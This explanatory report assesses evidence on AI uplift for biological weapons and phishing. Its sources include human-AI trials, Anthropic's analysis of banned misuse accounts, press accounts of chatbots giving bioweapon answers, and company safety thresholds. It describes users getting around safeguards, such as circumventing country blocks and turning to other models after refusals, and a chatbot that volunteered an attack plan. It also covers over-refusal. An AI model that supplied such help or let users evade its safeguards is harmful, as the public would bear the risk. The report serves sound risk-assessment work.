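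A person who knows something the model doesn't can score higher with the model than the model does alone, in which case the unused ability is negative. A chatbot also can't do bench work by itself, so a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues has no model-only score for comparison.

Even the score for the model alone depends on its tools. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) tested models without a human user and gave them two ways to operate the same functions: typed commands or a standard connection protocol. On simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with the protocol. On simulated shopping tasks, the protocol did slightly better, 64.4 to 59.5. A company that tests its model with poor tools could therefore greatly underestimate what the model can do, and the best tools may differ by task.

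The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks companies to describe their elicitation methods for this reason. It cites a 2023 finding that some techniques, such as training a model to use tools, can each raise the model's scores enough to rival those of much larger models.

### Models alone against the novices who used them

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. The table gives the results for four of the tests.

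| Test | Model alone | Novices with models | Unused ability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 25.3% | 23.9 |
| LAB-Bench | 60.5% | 42.2% | 18.3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.1% | 41.3% | −0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.7% | 27.8% | −17.1 |

The first two rows appear to use the best single model, and the last two use the average of several. Choosing the best model after seeing the results makes the gap look larger, since a novice couldn't have known beforehand which model to trust.

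The molecular biology result is still striking. The novices scored below experts who had only the internet, even though the novices' tools could have put them well above those experts. Handing in the best model's answers unchanged would have nearly doubled the novices' score.

Novices did much better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. But the test had only 18 questions, and some participants found its questions online. The novices also had up to four hours for each question, while the models answered from a single prompt. Those differences could explain much of the result.

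People using models also beat the average model working alone on the virology design exercise. But two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero, so the comparison partly measures the models' safeguards rather than their ability.

### Why users leave ability unused

Zhang and colleagues studied how people had used the models by having a language model label what participants wrote about their work. Participants had asked a model directly for an answer at least once in 80.5% of cases, tried to check what a model told them in 83.1%, and expressed doubt about which model's answer to believe in 51.9%. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants relied on the models too little, or at the wrong times. They report that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

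These percentages all fit a total of 77 cases, although only 57 people took part and not all of them had access to a model. The researchers probably counted each person once for every test they took. If so, the figures mostly describe the habits of the ten people who answered the written questions.

The molecular biology test gives no partial credit, so a novice who changes one correct choice in a model's answer loses all the credit for that question. If a model is right 49% of the time, and a novice overrules it on half the questions and is nearly always wrong when doing so, the novice would score about 25%, close to what the participants got. This is only an illustration, since participants could also have lost marks by choosing weaker models or leaving out part of the question.

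Users would have done better on this test if they had deferred more to the models, which knew more than they did. In a long project, deferring more could do harm, because one false instruction from the model may spoil everything after it. In Anthropic's planning exercises, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, read descriptions of difficult kidney cases. One group worked without AI. The other gave a first answer, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise. The doctors didn't have to write prompts, so the researchers could see how often they accepted a correct suggestion. An answer counted as correct if its top three diagnoses included the right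 one.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 37.2% |
| Doctors with GPT-5's suggestion | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The uplift is 20.3 points and the unused ability is 19.6 points. In 178 responses, the doctor's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Doctors corrected 85 of those and left 93 wrong. Following incorrect suggestions caused far fewer errors, since only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

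That balance might not hold for novices, who have less knowledge for judging suggestions. But it suggests that better prompting would recover only part of the unused ability. Bean and colleagues saw a similar problem among members of the public, whose final answers often omitted a condition that the chatbot had mentioned.

Uplift could therefore rise with no change in the model, as users learn and other people build software around it. A trial that finds little uplift from a chat window may then go out of date. Training might also raise uplift. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors took a course on using AI. Those with a model then scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. That gain is larger than in most such trials, but the trial compared doctors with and without a model, so it doesn't measure how much the course contributed.

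### Trials that keep the model and change the workflow

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to work with the same customised version of GPT-4 in one of two ways. In one, the model gave its opinion before the doctors answered. In the other, the doctors answered first, and the model then compared their assessment with its own and commented on both.

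Doctors scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second. The difference isn't statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of the model going second to 8 points in favour of it going first. The order may matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, on which doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher when the model went first, but this was one of several secondary outcomes.

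Doctors in both workflows scored only a few points below the model alone, which scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures). In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues with the same cases and marking scheme, doctors with ordinary access to GPT-4 scored only about 2 points higher than doctors without it, and the model alone beat both groups by about 16 points. The structured workflow may have closed most of that gap. But the doctors were different, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 between the trials, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a single trial with a chat-window group would have been.

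Everett and colleagues' estimate of uplift also needs caution because their 75% baseline comes from the first answers of doctors who knew that the model's opinion would follow. People may put less effort into an answer they expect to revise. In the kidney trial, the first answers of doctors in the same position were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the separate control group. Using those first answers as the baseline would have raised the trial's uplift from 20 points to 32.

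The clearest test of integration so far is by Google's researchers. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, gave 802 American adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Everyone had the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same screen. Only the hidden instructions differed. The control chatbot had a short instruction to answer health questions and keep a summary. The other version led people through a series of steps:

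1. It asked about the visit, the symptoms and the relevant medical history.
2. It explained what was likely to happen at the appointment.
3. It answered general health questions in plain language.
4. It suggested questions to ask the doctor.
5. It summarised the conversation.

| Result | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot with built-in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Users felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
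| Users felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Doctors rated the preparation as comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |

Integration raised the first measure by 16.8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 29. Doctors rated the conversations without knowing which version they were reading, and their ratings show a gain of almost the same size. So the results don't depend only on how users felt, but they don't show that anyone had a better appointment or diagnosis.

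The researchers randomised 5,960 people, but most dropped out early and only 13% had a conversation that counted. After removing conversations that were empty, off the subject or otherwise ineligible, the researchers kept 37% of the control group's conversations and 46% of the rest. Such uneven losses can make even randomly assigned groups differ, so the true gain could be smaller or larger than the measured one.

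Tan and colleagues' users didn't need to know what makes a good preparation, because the researchers had written that knowledge into the instructions. A tool of this kind gives everyone who opens it some of its builder's skill at using a model. This could matter most for novices, who often don't know what to ask.

In *Beyond Chat and Clicks*, Hao, Sun and colleagues (2026) watched nine people use unfamiliar data software and recorded 159 moments when someone couldn't go on alone. In 71 of those, the person didn't know what something on the screen was or where to find it. Such problems are hard to describe in a chat window because the user may not know what to call the thing that is confusing them.

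The researchers then built a tool that puts explanations and highlights directly on the working screen. In a test with 12 people, tasks took 25% less time with the tool than with ChatGPT Atlas, a chat-based assistant, and accuracy was 100% instead of 91.7%. Because Atlas is a commercial product, differences between the models may have contributed to these results. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could also come from a few mistakes.

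Volunteers in the try-outs for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* preferred text to video and voice, which suggests a richer interface isn't always better. But the researchers changed both the model and the interface for the final version, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

None of the weapons-related or phishing trials described so far compares the same model in different tools. Heiding and colleagues' automated emails did about as well without human help (a 54% click rate) as with it (56%), but no group used the same model through an ordinary chat window, so we don't know how much building the model into a tool added.

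Such a trial would need to be large. If the invented scores above were success rates, detecting the chat window's uplift (from 20% to 45%) would take about 51 people per group by the approximation used earlier, and detecting the integration gain (from 45% to 60%) would take about 170 per group. A research group that can fund only one comparison will usually compare having a model with not having one.

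### What 832 banned accounts can show

Misuse records are another kind of evidence, because some offenders have already built models into their work. In their study of malicious cyber activity, Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 accounts a three-part risk score from 0 to 100.

| Part of the score | Maximum | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection |
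| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's capacity to enable the harm, and the riskiness of the interface |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28) and explained about 8% of the variation in it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in risk scores among accounts that used only a chat window, only direct programming access or only coding tools.

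Guru and colleagues nevertheless argue that orchestration sets the worst offenders apart. Orchestration means linking a model's steps so that it carries out much of an operation itself. This seems to conflict with their finding about interfaces, since a coding tool that can take actions is much better suited to orchestration than a chat window.

Both claims can be true, because the interface is the product someone logs into, while orchestration depends on what they build around it. Two people can use the same coding tool, one to write a short program and the other to run a whole operation. Four fifths of the accounts had misused the coding tool, so most of these people already had the means to orchestrate. We would then learn little about how they worked from knowing which product they used.

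The evidence for orchestration is thin despite the large sample, and comes mainly from one espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The catalogue that the researchers used to classify activity has no category for orchestration, so they couldn't test whether it predicts risk across all 832 accounts. Among the activities in the catalogue, using a model to move through a network after breaking in was the strongest sign of a high score. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The scoring method partly produces this result, because it also gives points for serious consequences.

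The scoring system gives programming access and coding tools more points than a chat window because they can automate actions. Suppose the difference is ten points. If chat users and coding-tool users have the same average total, the chat users must have averaged ten points more on everything else. So equal totals don't mean that the interface had no effect.

One possible explanation is how accounts entered the sample. Guru and colleagues included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and banned, and that it had enough detail about. If Anthropic tends to catch chat users only when their requests are especially blatant, the chat users in the sample will be unusually serious offenders, and the comparison could miss a real advantage from the coding tool.

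The sample could also make the link between skill and risk look weaker than it is. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately go elsewhere. A sample without the most skilled people covers a narrower range of skill, which usually makes a correlation smaller. The measure of skill is also rough, because Claude graded it from each user's prompts and use of tools.

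Mishcon de Reya still reads the study as evidence of meaningful uplift for attackers with little skill. The weak correlation is compatible with that, but it would also appear if skill and the other parts of the score measured different things. Like other misuse records, the study has no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift, and its score isn't meant to. Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead of multiplying them, so an account with clear malice and no known victim can still rank high. They say the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

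The rise from 33% to 56% is also hard to interpret. The researchers accept that better detection may have contributed. Part of the score depends on the model's capabilities, so newer models could raise it without any change in the users, and a shift towards coding tools would do the same. The change may also be smaller than it sounds. If we assume the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would produce the whole rise.

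More narrowly, the study documents that some offenders have moved from asking a model for material to having it carry out parts of an operation, which gives investigators a reason to look at how people connect a model to the other steps.

### Phishing as a supervised process

Phishing is well suited to this kind of integration because nearly every stage takes place on a computer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes phishing run as an automated process, with people stepping in mainly to refine it. Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common the practice is.

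Comparing click rates would miss much of what automation adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person with a chat window sends 40 tailored emails a day, and the same person supervising an automated process sends 4,000. If 1% of the emails deceive someone in both cases, the expected number of victims rises from 0.4 a day to 40. A trial would have to include spam filters and measure results per hour of human work, as well as per email, to capture this difference.

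Whether automation lowers the skill barrier depends on who builds it. A beginner might never finish software like that of Heiding and colleagues, which they estimated took 260 hours to develop. Someone who got the software ready-made would need much less skill, just as the people preparing for a doctor's appointment didn't have to write their chatbot's instructions. Coding models may also make such software easier to build. Guru and colleagues expect that people with little skill will be able to build and run expert-level systems, but their data can't show how many have done so.

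For weapons, an integrated tool could similarly pass on skill during planning and troubleshooting. For example, it could keep track of earlier results and prompt a beginner for a missing detail. But it couldn't multiply attempts as it does in phishing, because each one would still need its own materials and laboratory work.

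## What has been seen of real attempts to get weapons help from chatbots?

People have asked chatbots for help with poisons and biological weapons, and some of them got detailed answers. The evidence made public in 2026 doesn't show whether those answers brought anyone closer to a working weapon.

Most of the evidence comes from three disclosures: transcripts from experts who tested chatbots, a newspaper report about hundreds of ChatGPT users, and five cases that Anthropic found among its own users. There is also a criminal case in India against a suspect who allegedly planned a mass poisoning.

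### Experts who tested chatbots

In April 2026, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* described more than a dozen conversations in which experts questioned chatbots about such weapons. AI companies had hired some of these experts to look for catastrophic risks in their products.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, was testing an unreleased chatbot in the summer of 2025 when it produced a plan for an attack. The plan included details he hadn't thought to ask about. The company, which Relman can't name because of a confidentiality agreement, then added safeguards that he considered insufficient. Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic and got an 8,000-word answer. The scientist found it partly inaccurate but thought it could still have helped a malicious person significantly.

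The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert also quoted in the article, doubted that an amateur could make a virus from scratch and worried more about experienced people.

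Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need in order to act. Google said its own biologists had reviewed conversations with an older version of Gemini and found only harmless, publicly available information. It added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the virus. (The newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

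Readers can't check whether the answers were too incomplete to be dangerous, because the newspaper withheld the details for safety. The argument that the information was already public is weaker, since Zhang and colleagues' control group had access to the public internet and still scored far below people who had access to models.

But these conversations weren't attempts to make a weapon, and the scientists asking weren't typical users. A microbiologist knows which follow-up questions to ask and can spot a wrong answer. The scientists also chose which conversations to share, so we can't tell from the transcripts how often the same chatbots refused or gave useless advice.

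In 2023, Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who ran the mirror-bacteria study, asked ChatGPT for help with assembling a dangerous pathogen. He put the unassembled biological pieces in test tubes and had a colleague take them to a meeting at the White House. The New York Times reports that the chatbot's instructions were accurate. The demonstration is evidence that an expert could obtain the pieces, but Esvelt could probably have done so without ChatGPT.

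### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). These users weren't known to be testing the chatbot. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

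OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. It said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information, and tells the police when it considers a danger credible and real. It banned these users but didn't report them to the authorities. US law doesn't require such reports, as The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* points out.

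The number of users who ask about weapons is hard to interpret without knowing why they asked. Someone who asks how to make a poison may want to kill one person, write a crime novel or see whether the chatbot will answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them seriously want a weapon and ask about it. If one in 200,000 of the others asks for some harmless reason, about 510 people will ask in total, and only 2% of them will be serious. A few hundred alarming conversations could therefore involve only a handful of dangerous people, or none at all.

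The published summaries also don't give the share of users who got a detailed answer, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards stopped, say, 490 of 500 people who asked or only 100.

Employees reportedly said that a high-school biology student could follow some of the instructions. They were probably judging how clear the text was, since there is no report of a student trying it. Clear instructions weren't always enough in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where nearly a third of the people with access to models failed at cell culture. Some poisons may be much easier to make than a virus, so the trial is a poor guide to the most common questions.

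CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a surge in dangerous questions after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The better model may have attracted more people with such questions, but the surge could also come from growth in users or closer monitoring. According to BGR's 2025 summary of OpenAI's system, software flags risky conversations about biology, a person reviews them, and the company may then suspend the account. A change at any of these steps could change the count.

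After a ban, OpenAI can no longer see what the person does. The police could have found out whether any of these users had bought equipment or tried to follow the instructions, but OpenAI didn't report them. As a result, nobody has publicly established what the users did next. There is a case for OpenAI's decision, since reporting everyone who asked would have exposed many harmless people to investigation.

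### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of biological research in the same report as its account of automated phishing. Anthropic says it knows of no private company that had previously published this kind of evidence about its own platform. The users were working scientists who had got around the rules that keep Claude out of certain countries. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

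| Subject of the research | Help from Claude | Anthropic's estimate of uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Filters blocked a request for help with a grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents | None given |
| Bird flu | Planning and designing studies, analysing data, interpreting results, editing | Limited and "primarily clerical" |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafting a complete grant application | None given |
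| Animal venoms | Building a catalogue of toxins and software for designing related molecules | None given |
| Toxins and proteins from dangerous microbes | Redesigning molecules on a computer, writing progress reports | None given |

All five are dual-use. The chikungunya and bird flu projects involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Such work can help scientists prepare vaccines or recognise a dangerous natural strain, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The venom project's stated aim was to find new painkillers and other medicines.

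Anthropic estimated uplift only for the bird flu case. It called Claude's help "clerical", which is an odd description of help with designing studies. Anthropic may mean that Claude saved the researcher some effort without adding expertise. It based the estimate on reading the conversations, so it had no measure of how the researcher would have done without Claude. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. The company thinks a stronger model would have helped substantially more.

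The orthopoxvirus application involved a much stronger model, Opus 5. In about an hour, one user had it draft everything from the central hypothesis to the experimental design and statistical plans. But this speeds up only one part of a project. If writing the application by hand would have taken four weeks and the research takes three years, the time saved is less than 3% of the total. The gain could be larger for someone who uses the extra time to develop several projects, or who couldn't have thought of a good hypothesis alone.

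These cases are weak evidence about novices and more relevant to the argument that trained people are the greater danger. Working scientists already know the literature, and some of those involved apparently had access to dangerous viruses and suitable laboratories. Anthropic had built its filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, so they did little to impede the venom and toxin projects.

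The five cases are also a selection from a larger set. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some of the others had notable dual-use potential, but Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company didn't say how many.

### Did Anthropic find a weapons programme?

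In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz calls the cases "several potential plots", which goes further than the company did. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

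Two former US officials who read the report before publication were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens.

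Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, disagrees with that reading. In Gounder's newsletter of 10 September 2026, he says it isn't possible to determine "what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so scientists have good reasons to study them. Military institutes, including those in the United States, also study infectious diseases to protect their troops. Before linking the research to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know the scientists' publication records, who funded them, and whether other evidence pointed to an active programme in that country.

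Koblentz accepts that hiding one's access to Claude could be a sign of secret weapons work, but says it could also mean that a scientist wanted the best tool available. Another specialist, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, made the same point. Every scientist who uses Claude from a blocked country has to get around the block, whether they work on vaccines or weapons, so getting around it is almost no evidence of which they work on.

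The request in the fifth case is more suspicious. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports to a national research programme. Most scientists don't need to do this when reporting to their own funder. Still, the researcher might have been protecting an unpublished result or following an ordinary secrecy rule.

Weber's argument depends partly on his view that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons. If he is right, some of their weapons scientists may well be using American models. That wouldn't mean the scientists in these five cases are among them, especially since Anthropic hasn't named the countries.

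Anthropic gives a historical example of why even an innocent scientist's conversations might conceal a weapons programme. The Soviet organisation Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a good reason not to treat a sincere medical aim as proof that a project is harmless. But if harmless-looking research also counts as a possible cover for weapons work, nothing a scientist types could clear them of suspicion, and investigators would need the kind of outside evidence that Koblentz lists.

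### Criminal cases

In November 2025 (August, according to The New York Times), Indian police arrested a 35-year-old doctor and accused him of trying to make ricin, a plant toxin, for the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already available online. Google said it didn't know enough to comment.

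According to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), India's National Investigation Agency has charged a doctor and two other men with plotting to poison people in public places. The state broadcaster's summary of the charges doesn't mention a chatbot.

Even if the investigator is right, it is hard to tell what ChatGPT contributed. Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) reports that the doctor had detailed instructions from a handler and used search engines and ChatGPT for research. In ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, an official says that the doctor's process "seemed to be perfect", but that he hadn't finished making the toxin. The police didn't yet know how pure it was or how he meant to use it. If the process was sound, he could have learned it from the handler, his medical degree, a web page or the chatbot.

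The trial could make this clearer if prosecutors release the ChatGPT conversations together with the handler's messages. Comparing them could show whether ChatGPT only repeated what the handler had already explained, which would have added nothing, or corrected a mistake by the handler, which could have mattered a good deal.

The investigation doesn't seem to have started with a chatbot company. ThePrint attributes the arrest to a confidential tip-off and doesn't mention a warning from OpenAI or Google.

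Another Indian case concerns conventional explosives. *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that one of the people charged over a deadly car bombing at Delhi's Red Fort is accused of using ChatGPT to research explosive rockets. He was the group's engineer and had tested such devices. The attackers used a car rather than a rocket, so the reported charges don't clearly connect ChatGPT's answers to the deaths.

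Pearl mentions members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who reportedly asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles that they then used in an attack. Pearl thinks a good book on the subject would probably have helped them as much. It is also unclear whether the chatbot gave the suspect in the ricin case any extra help, because the suspect also had search engines.

### From a question to a weapon

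A request shows that someone was interested, and an accurate answer shows that the model could give it, but neither shows that the person came closer to making a weapon. To show that, investigators would need evidence that the person acted on the answer, that it worked, and that they couldn't have got equally good help elsewhere. The experts' transcripts can't provide this evidence because the experts weren't trying to make a weapon. The other cases provide only some of it.

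| Question | ChatGPT users | Anthropic's scientists | Indian ricin suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they want a weapon? | Unknown | Unknown | Prosecutors say so |
| Did the chatbot give accurate help? | Sometimes, according to reviewers | No independent review published | Conversations not published |
| Did they do practical work? | Unknown | Some apparently did | Police say so |
| Did the chatbot make a difference? | Unknown | A limited one in the bird flu case, by Anthropic's estimate | Unknown |

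The evidence is better on narrower questions. ChatGPT gave detailed answers to people OpenAI later banned for asking, so the company's safeguards failed at least some of the time. If the allegation about the Indian doctor is true, at least one would-be attacker has consulted a chatbot.

An AI company can see more of a weapons project when the weapon contains software. The same September report from Anthropic describes a conventional-weapons case in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic could therefore see some of what happened after Claude helped, as well as the help itself. In biology, most of the equivalent work takes place in a laboratory, and the company learns only what the user chooses to type or upload.

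### Attempts that leave no record

The lack of a proven case is not strong evidence of safety, because each company sees only its own users. In the chikungunya case, requests that Claude refused went to another company's model. As Gounder notes, Anthropic didn't say which model that was or whether it answered. A company can count a refusal as a success even if the user then gets the same help from another company's model.

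Bans may not end a case either. The operators of the service that the chikungunya researchers used returned to Claude within days. Anthropic noticed, but a company that missed such a return would count the case as closed.

Anthropic considers openly stated malice a sign that a user isn't very sophisticated, because a more capable user would make the work look legitimate. The users companies identify may therefore be less skilled than those they miss.

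A company that finds no serious attempts to get weapons help in a year may still have missed some. If it catches one in five, then by the rule of three, finding none is compatible with an average of up to about three detected attempts a year, or about 15 attempts in total. Nobody outside the companies knows the true detection rate, and the companies may not know it either, because they can't count the attempts they missed.

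The record of actual attacks won't fill this gap for a long time. The New York Times puts the number of biological attacks worldwide since 1970 at a few dozen, most of them fairly small. If the number is 36, the average is about 0.6 a year. If chatbots doubled that rate, we would expect two or three attacks over two years instead of one or two, and random variation could easily mask a difference that small.

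## How do companies and governments act on this evidence?

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone knows how much it would help a real attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI have added protections once they could no longer rule out that a model would seriously help people with basic training make biological weapons. The strongest defences against phishing protect the login or the payment, so they apply whether a person or a model wrote the email.

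### From a trial result to a decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it described as a precaution. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could help people with basic science training make a weapon, but it could no longer rule that out based on its tests.

In its trial of people planning how to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic had set the threshold for ASL-3 at 2.8 times the control group's score. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, so the model would not have needed ASL-3 protections if the threshold had been applied strictly. But the control group scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 70%, and the Opus 4 group scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. If that is a margin of error, the true score could have been on either side of the threshold. People with the weaker Claude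 Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, which is below the threshold even at the top of the range, and Anthropic released that model with lighter protections.

A small laboratory trial in 2024 also influenced Anthropic's thinking. Eight people tried basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and the company saw no sign of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that a lack of hands-on knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people assumed. A trial of eight people doing basic work is very little evidence, and the later trial by Hong and colleagues suggests the opposite, since few beginners finished the core tasks.

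Anthropic doesn't repeat the planning trial for every stronger model. By February 2026, it assumed that any model about as capable as Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and it kept the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need them. This is cautious, but it means that a stronger model can get ASL-3 protections without anyone measuring its uplift at this threshold.

### The threat model behind the safeguards

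According to the February 2026 risk report, these protections are meant to stop individuals or small groups with modest resources who want a known chemical or biological weapon. The company prioritizes agents that could cause a pandemic. It expects a non-expert to need months and to ask dozens of questions over that time. The safeguards therefore don't have to block every answer, as long as they make sustained help unreliable.

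Filters check both questions and answers. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding a general way around the filters, and more than 100 people a month take part. As of February, it knew of no such method that had become public since May 2025, but fixing the ones testers found privately had taken longer than it hoped. It rated the remaining risk as "very low but not negligible".

That rating depends on the assumption about time. A brief failure of the filters would be much more dangerous if someone could get a usable plan in one session and carry it out alone. Anthropic says it has no confident view on this. Its later trials somewhat support the assumption, since no biologist produced a complete protocol in 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview.

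The rating also depends on the filters being switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that contractors' conversations had run without them for eleven months. Contractors are presumably easier to identify than the public, but a gap that long is a reason for outsiders to check whether a company's safeguards are working.

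### The thresholds now in force

The table compares the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, with the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The wording of OpenAI's threshold comes from AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model lets them do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
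| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and use it | None given |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Manage without one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |

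Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a threshold for models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale.

A fixed baseline stops the threshold from drifting. If each new model helps a novice only slightly more than the last, none would look dangerous compared with its predecessor, but the total gain over the tools of 2021 could be large. However, a fixed baseline makes the comparison harder to test, because researchers can't easily give a control group the internet as it was in 2021.

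Reaching a threshold has different consequences at each company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model that reaches the High threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest standards alone and now recommends them for the whole industry, arguing that if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

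Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons. It judges that its models haven't reached the threshold for new weapons, but it held this judgement "with some uncertainty" when it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and it kept the same biology safeguards. MCNAIR gives a reason for more doubt. It estimates that the human participants in one design task had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. A model tested on a small budget may look less capable than it would be if a well-funded team used it.

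### The disputed rating of GPT-5

OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry when it released the model in August 2025. It said the rating was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers.

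The two accounts differ on whether the original rating reflected a finding or only uncertainty. The downgrade is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public documents, in which the company still treated GPT-5.2 as High in December 2025. The downgrade may have applied to an internal measure. Better tests can justify lowering a rating by showing that the earlier one was too cautious. But outsiders can't tell whether better evidence or commercial pressure led to a downgrade unless the company publishes its reasons.

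### Is it right to act before uplift is shown?

In rough terms, a safeguard is worth having if:

chance that the model gives serious uplift × harm the uplift would add × share of that harm the safeguard prevents > cost to legitimate users

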